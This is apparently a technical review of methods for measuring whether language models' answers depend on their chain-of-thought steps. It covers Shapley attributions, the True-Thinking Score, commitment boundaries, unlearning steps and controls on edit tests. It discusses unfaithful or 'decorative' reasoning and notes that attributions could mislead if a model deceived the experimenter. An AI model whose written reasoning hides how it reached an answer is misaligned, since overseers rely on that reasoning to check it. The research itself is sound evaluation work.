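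The example chain contains the cafeteria sums, 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. GPT-4's attributions mostly match what a reader would expect. The 23 and the 20 depend on earlier mentions of the same numbers, and the first 3 depends heavily on the "23 - 20" before it. One commenter on the post noticed that the 9 seemed to depend more on the first 3 than on the second, even though the second is closer, in "3 + 6". The commenter argued that the second 3 is only a copy, and copying takes so little computation that it isn't concerning if a faulty copy doesn't affect the model's output. On this view, a test of the chain should give more weight to numbers that take more computation to reproduce.

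To measure how widely credit was spread, Gao calculated the entropy of each number's shares and averaged it over the example. Unlike Wan and colleagues, Gao did not divide the entropy by its maximum. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equal shares that would have the same entropy, which is easier to interpret.

| Model | Mean entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of equal shares |
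|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 0.796 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 0.967 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.133 | 3.1 |

Gao concludes that attributions become more spread out in more capable models, at least on this sample, which is a single sentence. Three unrelated figures would come out in increasing order one time in six, and these models also differ in how OpenAI trained them. The example can show that GPT-4 sometimes draws on several earlier numbers to predict a later one, but not how common this is or whether attributions spread out as capability increases.

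Dividing by the sum also discards how much the numbers matter in total. Suppose two earlier numbers have Shapley values of 2.0 and 0.1 in one model, and 0.02 each in another. The shares are 95% and 5% in the first model and 50% each in the second, so the second has the higher entropy, although neither number has much effect on its output. GPT-4's higher entropy could therefore mean that its output depends on more of the numbers, or that it depends less on all of them. The totals before normalisation would help to distinguish these explanations.

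Lanham and colleagues cite Gao's post for a rather different finding, that some tokens in the chain matter much more than others for the final answer. The two descriptions are compatible, because credit can be uneven in every model and still be more spread out in GPT-4. But Gao emphasises the spreading, and the post's entropies cover every number in the example, not just the answer.

### The order of the words

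Another commenter objected that Shapley values assume the players can join in any order, whereas order matters in language. But the calculation varies only the order in which numbers are revealed, and the text stays as the model wrote it, apart from the blanks. Revealing the 20 before the 23, for example, means scoring "_ - 20 = 3" and then "23 - 20 = 3". The orders only set the weights, and v(S) doesn't depend on the order in which the numbers in S are revealed.

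Measuring the effect of word order requires a different method. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) treats word positions as extra players alongside the words, so the inputs to score include scrambled phrases such as "film the good very is".

One could also allow numbers to appear only in reading order. *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a single permitted order, the credit for a step is v after that step minus v before it. Apart from the logarithm, these differences are the rises in the confidence curves that Lewis-Lim and colleagues plotted along the chain. In the majority example, the credits are 0, 1 and 0. The second copy gets all the credit because it completes the majority, and the third gets none, although it would have completed the majority equally well in the second's place.

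### Results already in the later text

A more serious difficulty is that the text after a blanked number usually contains results that the model derived from it. Blanking the 23 in the cafeteria chain, for example, leaves the 3 that the model calculated from it. The model would be very unlikely to write that 3 without the 23, but the Shapley calculation still scores the combination.

Suppose the 6 is always visible and v(S) is 1 when the model can get to 9. The model can get there by reading the 3, or by recomputing it as 23 − 20 if it sees both numbers. The credit each number gets then depends heavily on which orders of revealing the numbers are included in the average.

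| Method | 23 | 20 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, all orders | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Only orders with 23 and 20 before 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only orders with 3 before 23 and 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows are asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues introduced to take account of known causes. They give up symmetry but keep the other three properties. Putting causes first credits the root causes, while putting effects first credits the immediate ones, and each order is reasonable for a different question. The order matters here because a model that already has either the 3 or both 23 and 20 gains nothing from the other.

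Restricting the orders doesn't help if the model never redoes the subtraction. Showing 23 and 20 without the 3 then has no effect, so the 3 gets all the credit in every order, even though the model calculated it from the other two. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) describe the same fault in *Causal Shapley Values*, using an example in which season affects temperature and a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone. Ordinary Shapley values that treat the inputs as independent give season no credit.

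Their remedy is to redefine v(S) so that, when the features in S are set to their actual values, the other features vary as they would after that intervention. In the cafeteria chain, this means letting the model write the missing numbers itself. Given 23 and 20, it would normally write 3 again and go on to 9, so v({23, 20}) returns to 1 and the credit returns to 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The method can also separate direct from indirect effects. Here the credit for 23 and 20 would be entirely indirect, because it passes through the 3.

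Frye and colleagues note that people rarely know the full causal structure of their data. A chain of thought suits these methods in one respect, because a token can influence only what comes after it. But an earlier token doesn't necessarily affect a later one, and placing it first can change the asymmetric values even when it has no such effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If one input is declared to come first, even though it has no effect on the other, its value becomes 0 and the other's becomes 1/2. Ordering the numbers in a chain by reading order would similarly put many unrelated numbers in a fixed order.

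Using only reading order can also shift much of the credit towards the start. Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect seizures from one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps. Ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the recording. When they allowed only chronological order, the values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, because the rest of the signal added little information beyond those steps. A chain that keeps restating its results would probably show a similar pattern.

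Causal values avoid that bias if they average over all orders, but they take a lot of computation for text, since each v(S) becomes an average over many sampled continuations. In these continuations the model resumes its reasoning after the edit, whereas Gao's underscores leave the later text fixed. A commenter on Gao's post suggested a change that needs less computation: replacing a number and all its later repetitions with a variable such as X. That removes every copy of 23 but leaves the 3 derived from it, so it handles repeated numbers but not derived results.

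### Cost and unnatural text

Exact Shapley values require v(S) for every selection of numbers. Ten numbers have 1,024 selections and 20 have 1,048,576, so the method is impractical for long chains. Gao suggests a sampling method by Javier Castro and colleagues instead. It draws random orders, reveals the numbers in each order, and averages the rise in v when each number is revealed. A thousand orders of 20 numbers take about 21,000 evaluations. In the three-copy example, a sampled rise is 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so an average over 100 orders has a standard error of about 0.05. Rises in log-probability can vary much more, in which case the estimate needs more orders.

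Shapley values can also be computed by regression. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models that read images and text, describes one such method, KernelSHAP. It models v(S) as a baseline plus a fixed amount for each visible player, and fits those amounts by weighted least squares. The weights are largest for very small and very large selections, where one player's effect is easiest to see. With the right weights, the fitted amounts are exactly the Shapley values. The True-Thinking Score, a measure for reasoning steps, saves far more computation by testing each step in only two contexts, one with the earlier steps intact and one with them perturbed.

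Sampling doesn't make the inputs more natural. Gao warns that underscores and wrong numbers both make the text unlike what the model normally processes, so its behaviour may not be representative. The Shapley formula makes this worse because it gives equal total weight to selections of every size. With ten numbers, half the weight for each one falls on texts that show at most four of the other nine. Frye and colleagues describe an equivalent problem in census data, where mixing the features of two people can produce a record of someone who is both a husband and never married.

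Gao also cautions that the attributions may not match how information flows inside the model. They could mislead if the model were trying to deceive the experimenter, or if developers trained it to produce particular attributions.

### Expressions in worked examples

In *SalaMAnder*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied Shapley values to mathematical reasoning at a larger scale. They scored the expressions, such as 12/2 = 6, in worked examples in the prompt. The values therefore show which parts of an example help a model solve other problems, but not which steps in the model's own chain of thought its answer depends on.

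The paper defines v(S) as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong. Taken literally, this means an expression that turned a wrong answer into a right one would lower v(S), because a log-probability is never above 0. But the paper calls this log-probability a confidence score, so the experiments may have used a positive quantity.

To save computation, SalaMAnder samples at most m selections of each size for each expression and stores every result for reuse. The method needs at most 2mn² evaluations for n expressions. Xin and colleagues tested its accuracy on one worked example with eight expressions.

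| Samples per size (m) | Relative error | Selections covered for each expression, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 32 |
| 15 | 45% | 76 |
| 25 | 12% | 108 |
| 35 | 0% | 128 |

The last column follows from the number of selections of each size. The error fell to 12% only when the method covered 84% of all selections, so it saved little computation on this example. The savings would be large with 20 expressions, but the test doesn't show how accurate the estimates would be.

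Xin and colleagues then checked whether the values predicted which examples work well. They calculated values for 35 prompts with one worked example, and for 13 or 14 prompts with two or four examples. For each prompt, they counted the expressions whose average Shapley value was positive and correlated that count with the model's accuracy. The table gives averages over five datasets and the three prompt sizes.

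| Property of the prompt | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions with positive values | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Positive minus non-positive expressions | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Sum of all Shapley values | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Total number of expressions | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.10 |

The count of positive expressions predicted accuracy best on average, although it rises with the length of the example. On GSM8K with one example, counting all the expressions worked about as well for both Llama models (correlations of 0.76 and 0.71) as counting only the positive ones (0.76 and 0.70). The Shapley values helped more on other datasets, but for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on AQuA with one example, prompts with more positive expressions had lower accuracy. By the efficiency property, the sum in the third row equals the gain from showing all the expressions instead of none. Oddly,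 this direct measure of their usefulness predicted accuracy less well than a count did.

In another test, the researchers altered the highest- or lowest-scoring expression in each of two GSM8K examples. They deleted it, replaced it with dots, gave it a false result, or swapped in a different sum. Accuracy was nearly always higher after they altered the low-scoring expression than after they altered the high-scoring one, so the values partly reflected which expressions help. Yet none of these changes reliably caused a large drop. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, and Wang and colleagues, found much the same when they put false reasoning in their prompts.

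### Attribution with one removal at a time

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) apply attribution to a chain the model wrote itself. They presented their method, AttriCoT, at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. AttriCoT divides the question, the chain and the answer into units, typically sentences or paragraphs. It deletes one unit at a time, runs the model over the remaining text, and records how the average log-probability of each later unit changes. One forward pass measures a deletion's effect on all the later units, so a text with 100 units needs about 100 passes.

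AttriCoT then fits a linear equation for each unit, in which each earlier unit, if present, adds a fixed amount to the log-probability. This resembles KernelSHAP, but with much more limited data. Because the experiments used only single deletions and left out the optional penalty on large coefficients, each fitted amount is exactly the leave-one-out effect. In the majority example, AttriCoT would give all three copies a score of 0.

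A variant called AttriCoT-2x also deletes pairs of units. If it deleted each of the three possible pairs in the majority example once, every copy would get a fitted score of 0.625 instead of zero, but the scores would add up to 1.875 instead of 1. In a long chain, the variant would miss most redundancy of this kind because it tries only about as many pairs as there are units. With 100 units, that is about 2% of the 4,950 pairs.

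To evaluate the scores, the researchers deleted the top-ranked units together, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measured the fall in the later unit's log-probability. A larger area under the resulting curve means the top-ranked units had a larger joint effect. They compared AttriCoT with language models prompted to rank the units and with a method from *Thought Anchors*, which also deletes one sentence at a time but measures the change in the whole next-token distribution. These are the areas on GSM8K, with the better version of each competing method.

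| Method | DeepSeek Llama 8B | DeepSeek Qwen 14B | DeepSeek Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT-2x | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| *Thought Anchors* | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Best prompted ranking | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT also beat the other two methods in almost every pairing of model and dataset, though it barely beat *Thought Anchors* on logic puzzles. AttriCoT was likely to have some advantage because it ranks units by the same quantity that the test measures. The low scores for prompted rankings are more informative, because they show that a language model that reads the chain and lists the steps that seem important misses many of the units that the log-probabilities depend on.

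The extra deletions in AttriCoT-2x improved the scores by less than 1%. Perhaps few pairs of units can substitute for each other, or perhaps the variant tried too few pairs to find them. This test can't show which explanation is right, because all its deletion methods rely wholly or mostly on single deletions. A ranking that placed all three copies of a value at the top might have produced a much larger fall.

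The scores also compare how much each unit depends on the question and on the earlier reasoning. Reliance on the question was high at the start, fell as the chain developed, and usually rose again between about 50% and 80% of the way through the output. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues suggest that the model has reached an answer by then and is checking it against the question. If so, the model still draws directly on the question well after it has built up its own reasoning.

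They also calculated entropies, which can be loosely compared with Gao's. Credit was more spread out in the two models built on Qwen3 8B than in the 14-billion-parameter model, so size alone did not produce more diffuse attributions. The Qwen3 models write longer chains, and dividing by the maximum possible entropy only partly corrects for that. Their entropies also don't measure exactly what Gao's did, because they are based on leave-one-out effects, and a unit with a perfect substitute elsewhere in the chain contributes nothing to them.

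## The effect of single steps in long reasoning traces

Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for the chains that reasoning models write. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, gpt-oss-20b averaged about 97 sentences per chain on one set of hard mathematics problems, which gives more than 10²⁹ possible selections of sentences. Researchers have instead designed measures for single steps that need less computation. These measures differ in what they change, what text they leave after the changed step and when they elicit the answer, so they often identify different steps as important.

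### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each sentence of a chain twice, once with the earlier sentences intact and once with them altered. They first force an answer after the complete chain and call it y*. To score a step s, they cut the chain right after s, force an answer, and record the probability of y*. Comparing the original step with an altered version gives two differences:

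necessity = P(y* | earlier steps intact, s intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, s altered)

sufficiency = P(y* | earlier steps altered, s intact) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, s altered)

The True-Thinking Score is ½(|necessity| + |sufficiency|). The method alters a step by shifting its numbers by up to 3, as Gao did, or by deleting the step if it contains no numbers. In the earlier steps, it changes only the numbers.

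Suppose a chain of thought about a cafeteria's apples ends with "They have 9 apples," and that the probability of the answer 9 is 0.99 when the whole chain is correct, 0.90 when only this sentence is wrong, 0.70 when only the earlier sums are wrong, and 0.10 when everything is wrong. Necessity is 0.99 minus 0.90, or 0.09, so the model hardly needs the sentence when the earlier sums are correct. Sufficiency is 0.70 minus 0.10, or 0.60, so the sentence is often enough to produce the answer by itself. The score is the average of the two, about 0.35.

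Zhao and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 to include newer models. They call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, the mean score was about 0.03 and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

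### A Shapley value with two players

Without the absolute values, the True-Thinking Score is the step's Shapley value in a game with two players, the step and the block of all earlier steps. Let v be the probability of y* when some players are intact and the rest are altered. The Shapley value averages the rise in v from restoring the step over the two possible orders of the players. That rise is the sufficiency term if the step comes first and the necessity term if the block comes first.

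The absolute values matter when the terms have opposite signs. A step that raises the probability by 0.3 in one context and lowers it by 0.3 in the other has a Shapley value of 0 but a True-Thinking Score of 0.3. Zhao and colleagues chose absolute values because a model that follows a harmful step is still using it.

The method saves computation by treating all the earlier steps as one player, which can hide redundancy. In the earlier example of a model that takes a majority vote among three copies of a value, the third copy makes no difference when the first two are intact, because they already form a majority, or when both are altered, because it can't form a majority alone. Both terms are therefore 0, and so is the score, although the copy's full Shapley value is 1/3. The table gives the scores for all three copies, with the answer forced right after the copy being scored.

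| Copies the model needs | Score of copy 1 | Score of copy 2 | Score of copy 3 | Full Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Any two | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The sufficiency term detects the simplest redundancy, where any one copy is enough. It misses redundancy when a step needs some but not all of the earlier steps. A low score can therefore mean that a step is either redundant or irrelevant. The zeros for the first copy arise instead because the answer is forced before the later copies exist, so a step that only prepares for later ones gets no credit.

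Low scores can also come from the way the test measures effects. If the probability of y* is 0.999, lowering its log-odds by 2 reduces it only to about 0.993. A step with that effect in one context and none in the other would score 0.003 and count as decorative, although it could flip a less certain answer. The question also stays intact throughout, and the paper describes no filter for questions that the model can answer immediately. Some low scores may therefore come from easy problems that the model could solve without a chain.

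One of the paper's examples has a further problem. Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Altering the check changes the probability of the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion in either context. But because "cot x" contains no numbers, it remains in the earlier text even after that text is altered, and the model can copy it.

### Removing many steps at once

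Deleting low-scoring steps together tests whether the model can do without them better than deleting them one at a time. If the steps were only substitutes for one another, the model could lose any one of them but not all. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains on MATH, and accuracy stayed largely the same. Removing high-scoring steps lowered it quickly. The model could therefore mostly do without the low-scoring half as long as the rest remained, though the rest may have contained the same values or a sentence stating the answer.

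Stated answers can strongly affect the results of such tests. Before looking for important steps, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* deleted every sentence that announced an answer or was enough on its own to produce the right one. The sample contained only correct chains for problems that the model usually got wrong without reasoning. On the larger of two problem sets, only about a third of the chains from three distilled DeepSeek models still reliably led to the right answer after the deletions, compared with about two thirds of those from gpt-oss-20b. In many of the other chains, the forced answer presumably depended on a line the model could copy or nearly copy.

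The paper then tried deleting single steps, replacing them with filler, paraphrasing them, and replacing their internal activations with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, these edits had no meaningful effect. To find steps that matter jointly, the paper took the shortest opening stretch of each chain that was enough for the model to answer correctly, typically between a third and two thirds of the chain. It then removed steps from this stretch one at a time, making each removal permanent only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was not too improbable for the model to have written.

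The final sets were small. The paper compared three ways of choosing which steps to remove first: at random, by a ranking from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by gradients, which estimate how much each step affects the model's later predictions. The table gives the range of average set sizes across five models, as a share of the opening stretch.

| Order of removal | HARP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 24–32% | 22–33% |
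| Ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32–41% | 31–43% |
| Ranking by gradients | 23–28% | 18–31% |

For gpt-oss-20b on HARP, the gradient method kept roughly 14 of the 97 sentences in an average chain. Removing sentences in random order did almost as well, and slightly better for one model. This would be expected if a chain contains many different small sets of steps that are each enough on their own. When two steps can replace each other, the procedure deletes whichever it tries first, and the other then becomes indispensable. Which steps appear "important" therefore depends partly on the order of removal, a dependence that Shapley values average out.

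The random order also had an advantage over the two rankings because it made every step a candidate for removal, whereas they covered only steps that had survived an earlier selection. Even so, Gemini's poor result suggests that reading a chain is a bad way to find the steps a model does not need.

### The commitment boundary

Another approach leaves the steps unaltered and measures how much each one changes the forced answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* applies it to gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA's science questions. The researchers cut each chain after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the probability of the answer's first token. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises this probability the most.

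Confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed closer to its final level than to its starting level in every chain. On average, Gemma reached the boundary after 13 to 23% of the chain, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task.

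Before the boundary, models often considered and rejected other answers. Chains from gpt-oss-20b that included a confident wrong guess were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (about 688 tokens versus 306). Separate chains for the same problem usually shared most of their wrong guesses. After the boundary, the models started sentences with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often as before, so these words are a poor guide to whether the answer is still changing.

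The sample excludes every question that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and every chain that raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5. Correct answers that the model had before it began to write therefore can't explain the early boundaries. But the percentages don't describe chains in general, because the model could answer the excluded questions from the start. Requiring a large total rise in confidence also makes a large single rise more likely. The researchers also dropped chains in which different answers began with the same token, as 49 and 420 did in one case. This removed 51 of Gemma's 90 chains on AIME 2025, the harder set of mathematics problems.

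To test the boundary, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME 2025 by up to 5 and forced a new answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived, changes before the boundary | Answer survived, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions differ in how much correct text remained, as well as in where the numbers were changed. When the researchers altered numbers before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, so the model couldn't use later repetitions of the correct values. They kept the whole correct opening when they altered numbers after the boundary. Keeping the later text in both conditions would probably have narrowed the gap, since the model could have recovered some altered values from it.

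The text after the boundary also affects the answer. Changing half the numbers in it changed 28% of answers, even though the intact opening alone was enough to produce the original answer in every one of these chains. AIME answers are whole numbers, so some of the altered numbers were probably restatements of the answer, which the model could have copied.

Forced answers can locate the boundary only in a complete chain, because a larger rise might come later. So the researchers also trained probes to detect the boundary from the model's activations while the model is still writing. Stopping chains where the probes detected the boundary saved up to 55% of the tokens, depending on the model and task, usually with a small loss of accuracy. But an answer that looks settled can still change, as it did in *VERS*. Checking may also seem useless only because the answer is already right. A model that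 rechecks 70 and gets 70 again leaves the forced answer unchanged, but the same check might have corrected a wrong 72. The researchers caution that the later steps may have uses that forced answers don't measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

### Where influence peaks in shorter chains

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) also studied how a step's influence changes with its position in the chain, but they used chains of only 8 to 16 steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer fell. They measured this lead in logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. A fall of 100% means the lead disappeared.

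They conclude that influence peaks 70 to 85% of the way through the chain and then decays. Their own table shows more variation.

| Task | Steps | Peak, Llama 3.1 8B | Peak, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Peak, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA (logic with invented categories) | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Only three of the nine peaks fall between 70 and 85%, and two are at the very last step, so no decay could follow them. The design may also favour late peaks. An altered late step is the last thing the model reads before it answers, so it resembles the false final lines that models copied in Garcia's experiment. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that a small effect may only mean the earlier steps were already sufficient.

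On PrOntoQA, Gemma answered 99% of questions correctly, and its lead grew by an average of 52% when the researchers altered a step and cut the rest. They think the model had already computed its answer and was disconnected from its chain. But if it were disconnected, its lead would not change. A chain that consistently reduces the model's lead has an effect, even if that effect is unhelpful and too small to change the answer. The True-Thinking Score uses absolute values, so it would count this effect as influence.

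### Replacing a step with one the model might have written

Changing a number in a reasoning trace can produce text that the model would never write. *Thought Anchors* (2025), by Paul Bogdan and colleagues, avoids this by having the model write a different sentence at the same point and continue to an answer. The paper compares the final answers from many such runs with those from many runs that keep the original sentence, and counts the sentence as important if the two distributions differ. Bogdan and colleagues found that the most important sentences tended to be ones that planned the next part of the solution or backtracked from an earlier part.

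Letting the model resume its reasoning measures how a sentence directs the steps that follow, which a forced answer cannot capture. A plan such as "Let me count the odd cases instead" supplies no numbers and may barely change an answer forced right after it, but it can determine the rest of the reasoning. However, a sentence appears unimportant under this method if the model would soon have written the same idea anyway. Macar and colleagues observed this when deleted ideas returned later in the chain.

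### Unlearning a step

The problems of recovery and redundancy in the remaining text both arise from editing the text. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, edit the model's weights instead. They briefly train the model to make one reasoning step less probable, with a penalty that keeps its other predictions close to those of the original model. They ask the question again and have the model answer without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful.

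In the question about which band formed first, one step might be "The Shins formed in 1996." If the model's direct answer changes after it unlearns this sentence, the model was probably using that fact even without writing it down. In an ordinary edit test, changing the written chain could still have no effect on the same answer. The two results are compatible because post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate.

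Across four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, Tutek and colleagues often changed a model's answer by making it unlearn key steps. The models also wrote new chains afterwards that supported different answers. People's judgements of which steps looked convincing did not match the steps that mattered in this test. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the method applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain, and those are the cases in which edit tests tend to find a stable answer.

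In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (October 2026), Li, Bai and colleagues adapted the method to long mathematical chains, where a step often makes sense only in light of earlier ones. They keep only the text before a step, force the model to answer at that point, and measure how the log-probability of that answer changes after the model unlearns the step. The size of the change is the step's interventional credit. Later text can't compensate for the unlearned step because it isn't included.

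The method forces the model to answer just before the step is written and measures whether the model relies on the computation it would otherwise have written out. This can credit preparatory work, but it may work less well for a calculation the model can't do without writing, because the forced answer could be little more than a guess.

Li and colleagues found that unlearning high-credit steps changed answers much more often than unlearning low-credit ones. Accuracy on unrelated questions was similar in both cases, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the difference. They also deleted low-credit steps from 50 correct chains and hid the sentence that stated the final answer, a precaution that Zhao and colleagues don't describe. Accuracy generally stayed higher than when they deleted steps based on how much attention the steps received or how uncertain the model was while writing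 them, especially when they deleted a large share of the chain.

When they used the credits to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write shorter chains, average length fell by 62%, from 6,557 to 2,491 tokens, and accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. In the smaller experiment by Zhao and colleagues, training a 30-billion-parameter model on pruned chains kept accuracy on MATH at 88% and reduced the average length from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is one third. These results show that a model can learn to do without many of its steps, but not that it wasn't using them before the training.

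### Where the rankings agree and conflict

Much of the disagreement between these methods comes from what the model can read when it gives its answer.

| Method | What changes | When the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| True-Thinking Score (Zhao and colleagues) | The step, with earlier steps intact or altered | Right after the step |
| *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* | The chain stops one sentence later | Right after each sentence |
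| Altered step, rest deleted (Ye and colleagues) | One step | Right after the step |
| Single edits in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* | One step | After the remaining original steps |
| Resampling in *Thought Anchors* | One sentence | After new reasoning |
| Unlearning (Tutek and colleagues) | The weights | Without any chain |
| Interventional credit (Li and colleagues) | The weights | Just before the step |

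The findings conflict most over late steps. True-Thinking Scores are higher on average towards the end of the chain, but sentences after the commitment boundary barely change the forced answer. Both results can hold for the same sentence, because the forced answer shows what the sentence adds to a correct chain, while the True-Thinking Score also measures what it could do in a damaged one. After the boundary, a line such as "So the answer is 70" adds nothing to the forced answer, so it causes no rise in confidence and its necessity is close to 0. But if the earlier numbers are wrong, the same line may be enough to restore the answer, which gives it a sufficiency of up to 1 and a score of up to 0.5.

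Early steps cause the opposite problem. Before the boundary, the final answer may be improbable whether or not a given step is correct, so the step's True-Thinking Score and its effect on confidence are both small. Yet changing a fifth of the numbers in this part of the chain overturned 39% of gpt-oss-20b's answers, so the work done there matters. A measure that scores one sentence at a time gives most of the credit for that work to the sentence that completes it. In the majority example, the second copy is in the same position.

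The methods also give different results about which kinds of steps matter. Planning sentences rank highly under resampling, but *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* tried to sort important steps by function and got inconclusive results. It also found little relation between importance and position among steps in the opening part of the chain. Most steps with low True-Thinking Scores were intermediate calculations, but these may just be the most common kind of step in a mathematical chain.

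Li and colleagues compared the two methods directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model once with step labels from unlearning and once with labels from Zhao and colleagues' number changes. Accuracy was similar, but the unlearning labels led to shorter chains and a combined score for accuracy and length of 0.90, against 0.80 for the number-change labels. This comparison measures how useful the labels were for training, which is not quite the same as how well they identified the steps the model had used.

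The methods agree most strongly that few single steps have much effect on their own, and that a step's importance is hard to judge from the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the question and the start of a chain, then judged whether a marked step could be removed. It was right at most about 60% of the time, on a sample where guessing would give 50%.

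## Control experiments on the edit tests

Researchers have also run experiments on the edit tests themselves. In some, they check whether a result depends on things that have little to do with reasoning, such as the order of the answer options or the last line of the chain. In others, they apply the tests to cases where they already know the correct result.

### Questions the model can answer without the chain

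If a model can answer from the question alone, its answer may survive any edit to the chain. Garcia states this as a formal condition. Let acc be the model's accuracy with the intact chain and acc₀ its accuracy when it sees only the question. A study suffers from the question-solvability confound when

acc − acc₀ ≤ ε

for some small ε. Stable answers then say nothing about how the model uses a chain. Garcia asks researchers to show a meaningful and statistically significant gap before they interpret edits to particular steps.

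On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 3B answered 6% of questions correctly without a chain and 97% with one, so it easily meets this requirement. Garcia also wrote 60 synthetic problems that are hard to answer directly. On these, a chain raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 23% to 80%, but Qwen's only from 8% to 18%. Qwen's gain was not significant with so few problems, and Garcia treats its results on them as descriptive only.

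AQuA is the only one of the eight tasks Lanham and colleagues used in 2023 that has a clear accuracy gap. The chain changed many answers on LogiQA, but that task still fails the condition, which depends only on net accuracy. Stable answers are less trustworthy when a task fails the condition, but changed answers still show that the chain had an effect.

### Agreement between answers with and without a chain

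In their study of model size, Lanham and colleagues treated agreement between a model's answers with and without a chain of thought as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the measurement on three families of open models. In Llama 2, agreement generally rose with size from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the much smaller Pythia models, it fell until around 1 billion parameters and then levelled off or rose, whereas Lanham and colleagues had found the turning point at 13 billion.

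The smallest models showed high agreement because they kept choosing the same answer letter. Pythia 70M did so nearly every time on ARC Challenge, where its accuracy was no better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option was always A, it scored 100% without a chain of thought. Shuffling the options reduced its score to 26%.

In one check, Bentham and colleagues changed the order of the options between the answers with and without a chain of thought, so that a habit of picking one letter would no longer make the two answers agree. The results on ARC Challenge follow.

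| Model | Accuracy with chain | Agreement, same order | Agreement, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 24.0% | 99.6% | 23.0% |
| Pythia 1B | 28.0% | 35.6% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58.4% | 66.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.0% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.6% | 76.4% | 75.2% |

Their main correction divides the agreement rate by N, the share of questions on which the model, answering without a chain of thought, picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. N is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers a score, but it changes how models compare. A model that always picks A has an N of 1 and a normalised score of 1. A model that always picks the same content from four options keeps the same letter about a quarter of the time, so its N is about 0.25 and its normalised score is about 4.

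Before this correction, accuracy had almost no linear relation to agreement across models and tasks (R² = 0.025). Afterwards the relation was strong (R² = 0.74), and it was stronger still when the options were in different orders (R² = 0.86). Part of this relation is arithmetic, because a model that is right on a share a of questions without a chain and b with one must give the same answer both times on at least a + b − 1. Llama 2 70B scored 92.4% and 91.8% on ARC Easy, so its agreement could not have been below about 84%, regardless of how it used its chain.

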